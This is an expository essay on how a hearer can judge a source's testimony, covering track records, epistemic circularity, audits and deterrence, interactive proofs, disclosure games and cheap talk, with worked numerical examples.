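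A source's competence usually carries over from one claim to the next, because people rarely lose their eyesight or training suddenly. But sincerity can depend on what the speaker stands to gain from a particular statement. A good record is therefore often better evidence of a speaker's competence than of her sincerity when more is at stake.

### A hostile source with a perfect record

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how a hearer decides whether to trust a source when the stakes change. The source may be a friend, who shares the hearer's interests, or an enemy, who has opposed interests. The source knows the truth about a series of matters, some more important than others. On each matter, the source sends a message, and the hearer acts on it and then learns whether it was true.

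The source cannot prove good intentions by announcing them, because an enemy would announce them too. The hearer can instead judge by the source's conduct. A source who consistently gives accurate and valuable information becomes credible, so an enemy has a reason to do the same for a while. Sobel also described when the source gains by exploiting that reputation.

Suppose an enemy gains 1 point by misleading the hearer on each of four small matters, and 20 points by misleading him on a large matter that comes fifth. Once the hearer catches a lie, he never believes that source again. An enemy who lies about the first matter gains 1 point and loses his chance of 20. If the hearer is going to believe him on the fifth matter, the enemy should tell the truth about the four small ones and then lie about the large one.

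Suppose that half of all sources are friends, who always tell the truth, and half are enemies. The hearer expects enemies to lie about half the time on any matter, large or small, so he considers each true answer twice as probable from a friend as from an enemy. After four true answers, he puts the odds that the source is a friend at 16 to 1, or 94%, and the chance that the fifth answer will be true at 97%. But if every enemy tells the truth four times and then lies on the fifth answer, enemies have perfect records too. Four true answers are then equally probable from a friend or an enemy, and the chance that the fifth is true is only 50%.

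A hearer who understood this would ignore the fifth answer, so the enemies would gain nothing by waiting. Some of them would do better to lie earlier and take a point while the hearer still believed them. If half the enemies had lied by the fourth day, a perfect record would have a ratio of 2, and the hearer could be 67% sure that the source was a friend. How much he can learn from past honesty therefore depends partly on how many enemies find it worthwhile to lie early.

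The hearer benefits while an enemy is building a reputation, because the enemy supplies true information on all the small matters. The enemy has a reason to continue as long as future trust is worth more to him than the gain from lying now. Sobel took this to justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But by the same reasoning, the hearer has reason to be cautious when a matter is much larger than any in the record, or when the source has little to gain from being believed again.

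In a simple version of Sobel's model, a single lie exposes an enemy, because a friend who knows the truth never says anything false. But real informants make honest mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extended the model to sources whose private information is noisy, such as company insiders and financial gurus, and found that opportunists can then manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

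Honest mistakes make occasional lies hard to detect from a track record. Suppose an honest analyst is right 80% of the time, while an opportunist has equally good information but one time in ten says the opposite of what he believes. The opportunist is right 74% of the time. Each failed prediction multiplies the odds that an analyst is an opportunist by only 1.3. Even after 100 predictions with 26 failures, the opportunist's average, those odds have not quite tripled. If he saves his lies for the predictions that investors bet most on, the count of failures will also understate the harm.

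### Records that depend on the source's own word

So far the hearer has been able to check past claims independently. Jonathan Vogel described a case in which this is impossible. In Barnett's (2013) version, from *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to learn how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she believes the gauge has been right every time and concludes that it is reliable.

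Almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge. She compared each reading with a belief she had taken from that reading, so the two were bound to agree. She would have recorded the same perfect score with a broken gauge, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 1. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* contrasts her procedure with a real test, such as measuring the fuel with a dipstick and comparing the result with the gauge.

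People make Roxanne's mistake with speakers as well as gauges. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes someone who decides that a guru is reliable because all the guru's statements have been true, but whose only reason for thinking them true is that the guru made them. An investor who judges a fund by the returns its manager reports may be making the same mistake. Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to test a man's honesty by asking him whether he was honest, since he would say yes either way.

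Barnett's version of Reid's case is set on an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly, and fools answer at random. A visitor asks an islander whether he is a knight, and the islander says yes. If the three types are equally common, this answer raises the chance that he is a knight from 33% to 40%, because half the fools would have said no. But every knave would also have said yes, so the visitor is no better able to tell knights from knaves.

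Roxanne might likewise notice if her gauge jumped from a quarter to full while the car stood in a locked garage. Goldman similarly argued that if eyesight went wrong at random, people would see so many inconsistent things that they would stop trusting it. Checking a source for consistency can expose random error, but a gauge that always reads a quarter too high would pass, as would a liar who tells a consistent story.

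The philosopher William Alston used the term epistemic circularity for arguments that defend a source of belief with premises taken from that source. He was mainly concerned with perception. Testing the reliability of perception by counting how many perceptual beliefs in a sample are true is circular in this way, because one has to look, listen or touch to check them. Alston argued that the same problem arises for memory, reasoning and the other basic sources.

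Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion. At the time, he held that a belief is justified whenever it comes from a reliable source. If perception is in fact reliable, then the premises are justified and the conclusion follows from them in the ordinary way. But he admitted that this does not help anyone decide which sources to trust, because a crystal-ball gazer could likewise argue that if the ball were reliable, its record would show that it was.

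The main defence of circular arguments is that forbidding them leads to scepticism. If people may not rely on a source until they have independently established that it is reliable, they need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second. Eventually they will run out of sources or return to one they have already used. Some philosophers add that the only fault of circular arguments is that they fail to persuade people who already doubt the source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody doubts Roxanne's gauge and it still seems wrong that she could learn so easily that it works.

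The reply is a serious one for perception and memory, because nobody can test all their faculties without relying on some of them. It gives much less support to a hearer who lets a particular speaker judge her own track record. He can check her claims against his own observations, other people's testimony and later events. If none of these bears on the matter, he can admit that he has no usable record.

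Roxanne's case also challenges the view that hearers are entitled by default to believe what they are told. Suppose she may believe on the first day that the tank is full, simply because the gauge reads "full" and nothing counts against it. She can see what the gauge reads, so it follows that the gauge was right. Ten days like this look like good evidence that the gauge is reliable. Barnett argues that it is hard to accept the first step and reject the last, and defends, with qualifications, the view that she needed some justification for thinking the gauge reliable before she could trust it.

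Part of the difficulty comes from treating belief as all or nothing. If Roxanne is 90% confident in a reading, she should also be 90% confident that the gauge is right that day. Nine more readings that she cannot check give her no reason to raise that figure, even if she records each one as correct. A defender of default entitlement can say that the entitlement sets the hearer's starting confidence, and that only an independent check can raise it.

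### Following the best records

With genuine records for several experts, a hearer still has to decide how to use them. Goldman remarked that track records provide "no algorithm" by which novices can settle every dispute between experts. Herrmann answers that one exists for some disputes, in a part of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. The novice does not have to pick an expert. She takes an average of their predictions and gives more weight to those who have done better:

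$$\text{novice's prediction} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i} f_i}{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}}$$

Here $f_i$ is expert $i$'s current prediction, $L_i$ is the total penalty for her past errors, and $\eta$ is a positive number that controls how quickly an expert's weight falls as her penalties grow. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance of rain and has a total penalty of 2, while another gives 20% and has a penalty of 5. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the novice should put the chance of rain at about 77%.

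If the novice chooses $\eta$ well, her average penalty per round will exceed the best expert's by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M / T}$, where $M$ is the number of experts and $T$ the number of rounds. Increasing the number of rounds a hundredfold makes this bound ten times smaller. The guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one an adversary picked to make her fail.

The method has limits, some of which Herrmann spells out. The novice must learn each outcome afterwards, so the claims have to become exoteric, and the events have to form a sequence, as with weather or share prices. The method guarantees only that she does nearly as well as the best expert, so she may still do badly if all the experts are bad. The guarantee also applies to an average over many rounds and assumes that the loss in any one round is limited. An enemy of the kind Sobel described could score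 almost perfectly on that average and still do great damage on the one matter that was important.

Herrmann's novice listens to the experts without influencing them. Huang used a computer simulation to study what happens when the experts, too, choose their informants by track record. Its simulated scientists try to discover how often a coin lands heads. They consider six possible rates, from 0% to 100% in increments of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates her beliefs and predicts the next toss.

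The scientists in Huang's model differ in ability and habits. Each updates on her own tosses with a fixed amount of random error, and those with less error handle evidence better. Each also gives a fixed weight to the opinions of the scientists with the best records, a group that ranges from the top 5% to the top half of the community. She averages their conclusions without seeing the tosses behind them.

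Huang scored every prediction by how close it came to the outcome. A scientist who gave heads a 30% chance would get 0.91 out of 1 if the coin landed tails and 0.51 if it landed heads. A scientist's record is her average score so far. These records are perfect, in that everyone can see them and nobody lies, hides a failure or picks easier questions. Huang compared this community with one in which scientists ranked each other in the same way but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses, and averaged the results over 600 runs of 100 steps.

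The scientists who listened to those with the best records ended up less accurate on average than those who listened to nobody. The community also became much worse at recognising its experts. When scientists worked alone, the most highly regarded soon tended to be the most accurate, but this correlation was far weaker when they took each other's advice.

Huang attributes both results to early luck. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, others adopt their opinions, and the mistakes spread. Longer records do little to correct this, because by then everyone believes much the same thing, and records can hardly separate people who make nearly the same predictions. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, it takes about 84 tosses before a scientist who always predicts 70% can expect to lead one who always predicts 50% by two standard errors. Against a rival who always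 predicts 72%, the same lead takes about 8,400 tosses.

To test this explanation, Huang changed the model in two ways. In one version, the scientists waited until the 51st toss before consulting anyone. Their accuracy improved greatly. At that point they could recognise experts as well as the solitary community could, but this ability declined once they began to share opinions. In the other version, half the scientists chose informants at random. This helped a little by keeping opinions more varied, but some scientists ended up taking advice from people with poor records.

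Real communities may find both remedies hard to apply. Experiments cost money, some questions allow few predictions, and a scientist who ignores well-known results may have trouble publishing. Individuals also have little reason to consult people with poor records for the community's benefit. Huang suggests that psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings could not be reproduced when others repeated the experiments, may be partly due to the prestige of striking early results, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

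A simulation about coins cannot show how often this happens in science. Huang also discusses a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which agents slowly learn from their own experience whom to consult. Eventually the most reliable agents study nature directly and the others rely on them. The agents explore almost at random for a long time before they settle on informants, so they are less likely to follow someone who was merely lucky at the start.

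## Checkability: what verification can and cannot secure

A track record is evidence about a source, so the hearer must still infer from it whether a particular claim is true. He can skip that step if he can check the claim itself. If a notorious liar tells him that 83 × 97 = 8,051, he can multiply the numbers himself, after which the liar's history and motives make no difference.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) distinguishes verification from testimony by whether people can inspect a claim directly. If they can, as with a mathematical proof or an experiment whose methods are open to view, they are right to ignore the source, because knowing who made the claim adds nothing to what they can learn by inspection. If they cannot, the speaker's expertise and motives are evidence. Loi concludes that judging an argument only on its merits is sound practice for proofs, but that a hearer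 who treated testimony the same way would throw away information they need.

The distinction between claims a hearer can check and claims he must take on trust is less sharp in practice, because people make mistakes when they check. A hearer who gets one long multiplication in ten wrong still has some reason to rely on a good mathematician's answer. Even a correct check covers only the claim that was checked. An estate agent can tell a buyer only true, easily confirmed things about a house and still leave out the damp in the cellar.

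### Degrees of checkability

A claim is checkable if the hearer, or someone acting for him, can establish whether it is true without taking the source's word for it. How much this helps him depends on who can check it, when they can do so, what resources checking takes, and whether the source controls the check.

A house buyer can count the bedrooms himself, but he needs a surveyor to inspect the roof. He is still relying on testimony, but now it is the surveyor's instead of the seller's. This helps if the surveyor is more likely to be right or has less reason to mislead him, and if the buyer can tell a competent surveyor from a bad one. When someone reports a toothache, he can't turn to a third party in the same way, because nobody else can feel the pain.

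A check can also come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses agreements with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. If a country needs one year to turn diverted nuclear material into a bomb, inspectors who discover the diversion after two years learn the truth too late to protect anyone. In Goldman's eclipse example, anyone in Santa Fe can check the prediction in 2130, but that does not help someone who has to act on it today.

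Whether a check is worth making depends on how much doubt it would remove and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a seller says his roof is sound, the buyer is 90% sure that it is, a bad roof would cost the buyer £20,000, and a surveyor who is always right charges £500. Without a survey the buyer faces an expected loss of £2,000, so he should pay for one. If he were already 99% sure, the expected loss would be only £200, and he would do better to take the seller's word. A hearer may therefore reasonably leave many checkable claims unchecked, and his belief in them rests on testimony as much as his belief in claims nobody can check.

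A source who controls the check can hide results she dislikes. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes two arrangements. Under mandatory disclosure, the source must reveal whatever she has discovered, for instance because she has hired a trusted third party to certify that she is withholding nothing. Under full verifiability, an equally trustworthy certifier can confirm exactly what she discovered, but she can stop him from reporting anything.

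Suppose a bad product has a 20% chance of passing a laboratory test and a good product has a 90% chance. If the manufacturer must publish the result of a single test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of the product being good. If the manufacturer can order five independent tests in private and publish only a pass, a bad product has a 67% chance of passing at least once, and a good one is almost certain to. The published pass has a ratio of only about 1.5, although the laboratory has done nothing wrong and any buyer can confirm that the pass is real.

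### Checks as evidence and as deterrents

A check can help a hearer even if nobody carries it out. An accountant who compares an expense claim with the receipt gets evidence about that claim. If employees know that she might ask for receipts, they have less reason to invent taxi rides, so she also has more reason to believe the claims she doesn't check. But the prospect of a check can improve those claims only by changing what employees do, such as by discouraging lying or encouraging care. It doesn't correct a fare that an employee honestly misremembers.

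Suppose an auditor selects reports at random, so that each has a probability *f* of being checked, and that she recognises every false report she checks. A single false report escapes with probability 1 − *f*. If there are *k* false reports, the chance that all of them escape is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ escape}) = (1-f)^k$$

If an auditor checks 5% of reports, a single false report escapes 95% of the time, while sixty all escape only 4.6% of the time. With fourteen, she has a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one. She will therefore probably expose a habitual liar but miss someone who lies once. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false report, she would have to check 95% of all reports. A low audit rate gives her little evidence against the kind of enemy Sobel described, who tells the truth until a single lie is worth a great deal.

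These figures get worse if the auditor makes mistakes. If she recognises only half of the false reports she checks, a 5% audit works like a perfect audit at 2.5%, and the chance that all sixty false reports escape is 22%. She may also raise false alarms by condemning true reports, a possibility that *Imperfect Inspection Games* allows for. Suppose 1% of reports are false, and the auditor catches all of these but also condemns 2% of the true reports she checks. Out of 10,000 checked reports, she will condemn 100 false ones and 198 true ones, so about two-thirds of the people she accuses will be innocent.

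Deterrence depends on what the speaker stands to gain and lose. *Timely inspection and deterrence* counts inspections as a deterrent if a person can expect to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them. Let *g* be what a liar gains if the auditor misses the lie, and *L* what he loses if she catches it, both compared with telling the truth. He gains *g* with probability 1 − *f* and loses *L* with probability *f*, so lying is a bad bet when

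$$(1-f)\,g - fL < 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad f > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

Avenhaus uses random ticket control on public transport to show how inspectors can use game theory to decide how much effort to spend. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and a passenger caught without one pays €60. Compared with an honest passenger, he saves €3 if nobody checks him and loses €57 if somebody does. Inspectors can deter him by checking more than 3/60, or 5%, of passengers. At that rate they would miss a fare dodger on about 95% of his journeys, but he would still do better on average to buy a ticket.

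The formula assumes that the passenger cares only about his average gain or loss. Many people would buy a ticket even if nobody checked, so they don't need to be deterred. Others may be desperate, or wrongly confident that they can spot an inspector. The formula also assumes that inspectors choose whom to check at random, that they catch every fare dodger they check, and that the passenger can pay the fine. False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a passenger gains less by buying a ticket if he might be fined anyway.

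The most serious difficulty arises when a liar can gain far more from one lie than he would lose if caught. If a company director can steal £1 million with a false report and would lose only £10,000 if the auditor caught him in time, the auditor would have to check more than 99% of such reports to deter him, which is almost as much work as checking them all. And if the speaker can always deny a lie, like those that Tergiman and Villeval's experts continued to tell, the auditor has almost no chance of catching it, however many reports she checks.

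The speaker must also know the audit rate and believe that the auditor will stick to it. He has some reason to doubt this, because an auditor who has deterred everyone finds nothing and may stop checking. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes the role of "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

An auditor can save a lot by committing in advance to how often she will check. Suppose a check costs £10 and prevents £100 of harm if the report is false, and an audit rate just over 5% is enough to deter lying. An auditor who decides afresh each time will not check when fewer than 10% of reports are false, because the expected harm per report is then below £10. Speakers who realise this will start lying again. The balance settles at 10% of reports being false, where each report costs the auditor £10 on average whether she checks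 it or not. If she can bind herself to checking slightly more than 5% of reports, self-interested speakers stop lying and her average cost falls to about 50p per report.

### Claims that are hard to find and easy to confirm

An answer can be easy to check even when the source had to work hard to find it. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 could divide it by each prime in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-third, which is 83. But if a source tells them the numbers are 83 and 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap is much wider for larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a method by which today's computers could recover well-chosen primes of that size from their product in a reasonable time.

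The two factors are a certificate, which is something a source supplies with a claim so that a weaker party can confirm it. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, describes a large class of mathematical claims, known as NP, in these terms. Every true claim in this class has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding that proof would take far too long. The paper calls the party who supplies the proof the prover and the party who checks it the verifier. The prover's advantage over the verifier may be much greater computing power, which corresponds closely to the expert's competence, or some extra information, which corresponds closely to the lookout's position.

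A claim may have a certificate even though its denial has none. A programmer who says that a program has a fault can supply an input for which it gives the wrong answer, and anyone who knows the right answer can run the program and see it fail. If she says that the program has no faults, no single input can show that she is right. Even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to try. A thousand random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in a million, and someone who planted a fault could make it much rarer.

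Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets a precise specification, but such a proof is usually much harder to produce than an input that makes the program fail. A company can safely act on a fault report from an anonymous stranger who supplies such an input, because it can run the input itself. If the same stranger reports that he looked for faults and found none, the company has to ask whether he knew how to look, whether he tried, and whether he would have told them about a fault. Many reassuring reports raise the same questions, such as that a drug has no serious side effects or that there is no tiger in the forest.

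### How a weak verifier can test a powerful prover

For some claims, a verifier who cannot get a certificate can still test the source by asking questions. The method of Goldreich and colleagues is easiest to see with graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. For example, two railway maps that use different station names are isomorphic if their stations can be matched so that all the connections agree.

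If two graphs are isomorphic, the matching of their points is a certificate, because a verifier can check that the lines agree. To show that two graphs are not isomorphic, a verifier could rule out every matching, but for graphs with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. There is often a shortcut, such as when one graph has more lines than the other. However, nobody has found a short certificate of non-isomorphism that works for every pair.

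Suppose a prover with vast computing power says that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier does not trust her and is far too weak to work it out for himself. He can test her claim as follows:

1. He secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. He makes a copy of the chosen graph, renames its points at random, and sends her the copy.
3. She tells him which of the two graphs he copied.
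4. He compares her answer with the coin toss and rejects her claim if she is wrong.
5. If she is right, he repeats the test with a new coin toss and a new renaming.

If the graphs really are different, the copy is isomorphic to only one of them. The prover can use her computing power to find out which, so she always answers correctly. If she is lying and the graphs are isomorphic, the verifier was equally likely to produce that copy from either graph. The copy contains no trace of the coin toss, and no amount of computing power can recover it. She can only guess, and she will be right half the time. Her chance of surviving 20 rounds is

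$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million. Goldreich and colleagues have the verifier send all the copies at once, which gives the same result.

Computer scientists call such a procedure an interactive proof if it has two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however she behaves, has more than a tiny chance of convincing him of a false one. The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover's character. Twenty correct answers have a likelihood ratio of about a million, so even if he initially gave her claim only one chance in a thousand of being true, he should now be 99.9% sure of it.

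A perfect score here is much stronger evidence than a perfect track record, because every question the verifier asks bears on the claim at issue, so he does not have to reason from checked claims to an unchecked one. Even a prover with the worst possible motives could not answer correctly unless the graphs were different.

The verifier must keep his coin tosses secret in this procedure, since a prover who saw them could give the right answers without looking at the graphs. Goldreich and colleagues note, though, that Goldwasser and Sipser showed how to replace any interactive proof that uses secret coins with one that uses public coins. The verifier still needs randomness, because if the prover could predict every question, interaction could establish only what she could have proved with an ordinary certificate. He also has to accept a small risk of being fooled, because only claims with ordinary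 certificates have interactive proofs without that risk.

An informant who wants to protect her sources may be reluctant to hand over a certificate. Goldreich and colleagues showed that she can sometimes convince the verifier without revealing it. Suppose she knows how to match two isomorphic graphs and wants to keep the matching secret. She sends him a randomly renamed copy of one of them. He tosses a coin to pick one of the original graphs, and she shows him how the copy matches it. If the originals did not match each other, no copy could match both, so she would fail at least half the time. The verifier sees only a renamed copy of one graph and the renaming that produced it, both of which he could have made himself. This is called a zero-knowledge proof. If secure encryption is possible, every claim in NP has one.

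People can use something like the graph test outside mathematics. Suppose a man cannot taste any difference between two wines and doubts a friend who says that she can. He can toss a coin to choose one of the wines, pour it where she cannot see, and ask her which it is, repeating this 20 times. She may make a few mistakes even if her claim is true, so he should not reject it after the first. If she gets at least 17 right, he has good evidence that does not depend on her word or on his own ability to taste the difference. Someone guessing would do that well only about 0.13% of the time.

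However, the test shows only that she can distinguish the wines, not that one of them is better, that it comes from the vineyard she named, or that it tastes to her as she describes. A hearer can test a claim this way only if it is exact enough to determine which answers would be wrong and he can produce questions whose answers he already knows. Graph isomorphism meets both requirements because everyone agrees on what counts as a matching. The dentist cannot test her patient's statement that a toothache is severe this way, because "severe" has no agreed boundary and she has no pains of known severity to present.

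Even an exact proof establishes only the formal claim, which differs from the one the hearer cares about. A prover may convince him that two railway maps show different connections, but to conclude that the railways themselves differ, he also has to trust whoever drew the maps.

### What silence reveals

A source whose statements the hearer can verify may still mislead him by leaving things out, as the estate agent did with the damp. Under some conditions, though, leaving things out doesn't work. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can report or conceal any piece, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom showed that the salesman will reveal everything relevant to the purchase,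 and noted that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument.

Suppose a product comes in four equally common grades, A, B, C and D, worth £4, £3, £2 and £1 to buyers. Each seller knows his grade and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, £2.50. Sellers of A and B could get more by proving their grades, so they do. Buyers realise that the remaining sellers must have C or D and offer them £1.50. Sellers of C then do better by proving their grade too, so only sellers of D stay silent, and buyers can infer their grade without proof.

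Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's proof, a seller can always prove what his product is worth, so he never has to accept less. Buyers who understand how sellers behave judge worth correctly on average, so they do not overpay on average. Since no seller gets less than his product is worth, none can get more. Vague statements do not help the seller, because a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard will assume that it only just meets it.

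Buyers in this model learn all the grades without relying on sellers' sincerity, even though every seller of a poor product would like to hide its grade. But the result depends on other demanding conditions. Milgrom pointed out that buyers must be able to verify statements such as "I have reported everything I know", as well as facts about the product. This is a claim that something doesn't exist, like saying a program has no faults, and such claims are often the hardest to check.

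If some sellers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, others can conceal bad information by pretending to have none. Suppose half of all sellers never had their products graded. Buyers cannot tell an ungraded product, worth £2.50 on average, from one whose seller is concealing a C or a D, so they will pay about £2.17 for either. That is more than a seller could get by proving a C. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) extends this reasoning to cases where the amount of evidence varies, such as a hedge fund that can pretend to have a shorter trading record. An investor who sees five good years cannot tell whether the fund is five years old or has left out five earlier bad years.

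Sellers may also stay silent because proof is expensive. Suppose a certificate costs 60p. If buyers expect both C and D to be silent, they offer £1.50 for silence, and the seller of C stays silent because he would make only £1.40 by proving his grade. But if buyers expect only D to be silent, they offer £1, and the seller of C does better by paying for the certificate. Either expectation, if buyers hold it, turns out to be correct. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, argue that economists have been wrong to assume that a cost of disclosure always leads some sources to withhold information. They find that all sources can still disclose despite such costs, especially where very bad outcomes are common, because buyers then take silence as a sign of a very bad outcome.

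*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a case in which any certification cost, however small, prevents full disclosure. The sources have exact observations of something that keeps changing, and they differ only in how old their observations are. A fresh observation is worth much more than one a day old, but another day makes hardly any difference to a very old one. Sources therefore pay to certify the age of fresh observations, but beyond some age certification is not worth the price, so the hearer cannot tell which stale reports are older.

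Bertomeu and colleagues combine the cost of proof with the possibility that a source has nothing to disclose. They treat both as a single cost that only the source knows, which is infinite when the source has no information. A hearer then has to consider several explanations for silence besides bad news. When they fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts, they found that costs were high on average and varied considerably. Many of the forecasts were bad news, which simpler models with a fixed cost could not explain.

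The buyer's own limits can also prevent disclosure. Milgrom found that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the worst he has heard. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines buyers who have only a few possible actions. Suppose the price is fixed at £2.40 and the buyer can only buy or decline. If all four sellers stay silent, he expects the product to be worth £2.50 and buys. The seller of A has no reason to prove his grade, since he makes the sale anyway, and the sellers of C and D benefit from his silence.

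Unravelling also requires hearers to be suspicious enough of silence, and experiments suggest that many are not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and these beliefs largely explained why some senders withheld more than others. In the four-grade example, if buyers kept paying £2.50 for a silent seller's product, the sellers of C and D would never have a reason to disclose their grades.

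A hearer can interpret a source's silence only if he knows what the source wants him to believe. A salesman always wants to sell more, so whatever he conceals is probably unfavourable. Patients' motives vary more. A patient who mentions no pain may have none, or may be hiding it for fear of an operation, while another may keep quiet about a recovery because she wants more time off work. A doctor cannot interpret either silence without some idea of the patient's interests.

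## Interests and sincerity: when a source has reason to mislead

Anyone who interprets a statement needs to know what the speaker wants. Suppose a mechanic can tell with 99% accuracy whether a customer's brakes need replacing, but he tells every customer that they do because he earns more that way. He is as likely to say so when the brakes are sound as when they are worn. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the customer no reason to believe it, however well he knows brakes.

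Most customers are better off than this, because some mechanics are honest. Let *s* be the share of mechanics who say what they believe, and suppose the rest always recommend new brakes. If every mechanic forms the right belief with probability *c*, whether the brakes are worn or sound, a recommendation has a ratio of

$$\frac{sc + (1-s)}{s(1-c) + (1-s)}$$

With *c* at 99%, the ratio is 99 if all mechanics are honest, about 9 if nine in ten are, and about 2 if half are. If half are dishonest, even perfect competence would not raise the ratio above 2. A customer who cannot tell which mechanics are honest therefore gains very little when mechanics get better training.

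### How interests distort sincere reports

Interests can also make a report less accurate even when the speaker believes it. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defendants regularly hire in a certain kind of lawsuit. Her reputation with them depends on how strongly she testifies today, and this may affect what she concludes as well as what she says.

Goldman also cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of more promising drugs, which would innocently explain some of the gap. But suppose the drugs were equally good and the nonprofit-sponsored studies were all correct. Then the company-sponsored studies failed to reach 33 of every 38 unfavourable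 conclusions they should have reached, and they were only about 1.15 times as likely to avoid an unfavourable conclusion when the drug didn't deserve one as when it did. A reader who knows only the two percentages cannot tell which explanation is right.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that a doctor with a conflict of interest is often unsure which treatment is best for her patient, honestly tries to work it out, and concludes that it is the one that pays her more. They argue that this is more common than the case people mistakenly imagine, in which the doctor knows that another treatment is better for the patient but chooses the one that pays more. They think many doctors with ties to opioid manufacturers reasonably, or at least plausibly, believed that the drugs they overprescribed were appropriate for their patients' pain.

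According to Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed the American energy company Enron still rated it "Buy" or "Strong Buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees since 1986, and the banks' analysts were under pressure to help win such business. An analyst who has talked herself into a recommendation will pass any test of whether she believes it. Threatening to punish liars won't make her more accurate either, because she doesn't think she is lying.

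A lawyer can mislead a jury even with unbiased experts. If he consults 20 and calls only the one who agrees with him, that expert can still testify sincerely.

### How much cheap talk can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the hearer cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how much a source can convey through such messages when her interests differ somewhat from the hearer's. In their model, the source and the hearer both know exactly how their interests differ.

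Imagine that the source is the head of a department and the hearer is a finance director who must decide how much money to give it. She knows how much the department needs, *m*, as a fraction of the largest possible grant. He thinks *m* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He would like to give exactly *m*, while she would like him to give *m* + *b*, where *b* is her bias. If he gives *y*, their losses are

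$$\text{hearer: } (y-m)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{source: } (y-m-b)^2$$

Suppose the bias is 0.05 and he believes any figure she names. If she needs 0.50, she will ask for 0.55. Once he learns to subtract 0.05, she will ask for 0.60, and so on. So he cannot rely on her to reveal exactly how much she needs.

She can still tell him something if she names a range instead. Suppose cut points $a_0 = 0 < a_1 < \dots < a_n = 1$ divide the scale into intervals, and she says only which interval contains *m*. His best response is to give the midpoint of that interval. This arrangement will last only if she never gains by naming the wrong interval, so when her need falls exactly on a cut point, she must be indifferent between the grants for the intervals on either side. That happens when the grant she would like, $a_i + b$, is halfway between the two midpoints:

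$$a_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_{i-1}+a_i}{2} + \frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

which rearranges to

$$a_{i+1} - a_i = (a_i - a_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each interval must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it, which is 1/5 when the bias is 1/20. If there are three intervals and the first has length *w*, their lengths add up to 3*w* + 3/5. This must equal 1, so *w* is 2/15 and the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would not fit, because the increases alone would add up to 6/5. She can tell him at most which of three intervals her need falls in, and he will give 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 accordingly.

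She has no reason to exaggerate under this arrangement. If she needs 0.45, she would like 0.50. Telling the truth gets her 0.30, which is 0.20 too little, but claiming to be in the top interval gets her 0.73, which is 0.23 too much. The top interval covers more than half the scale, so her messages are least precise about the large needs she would like to claim.

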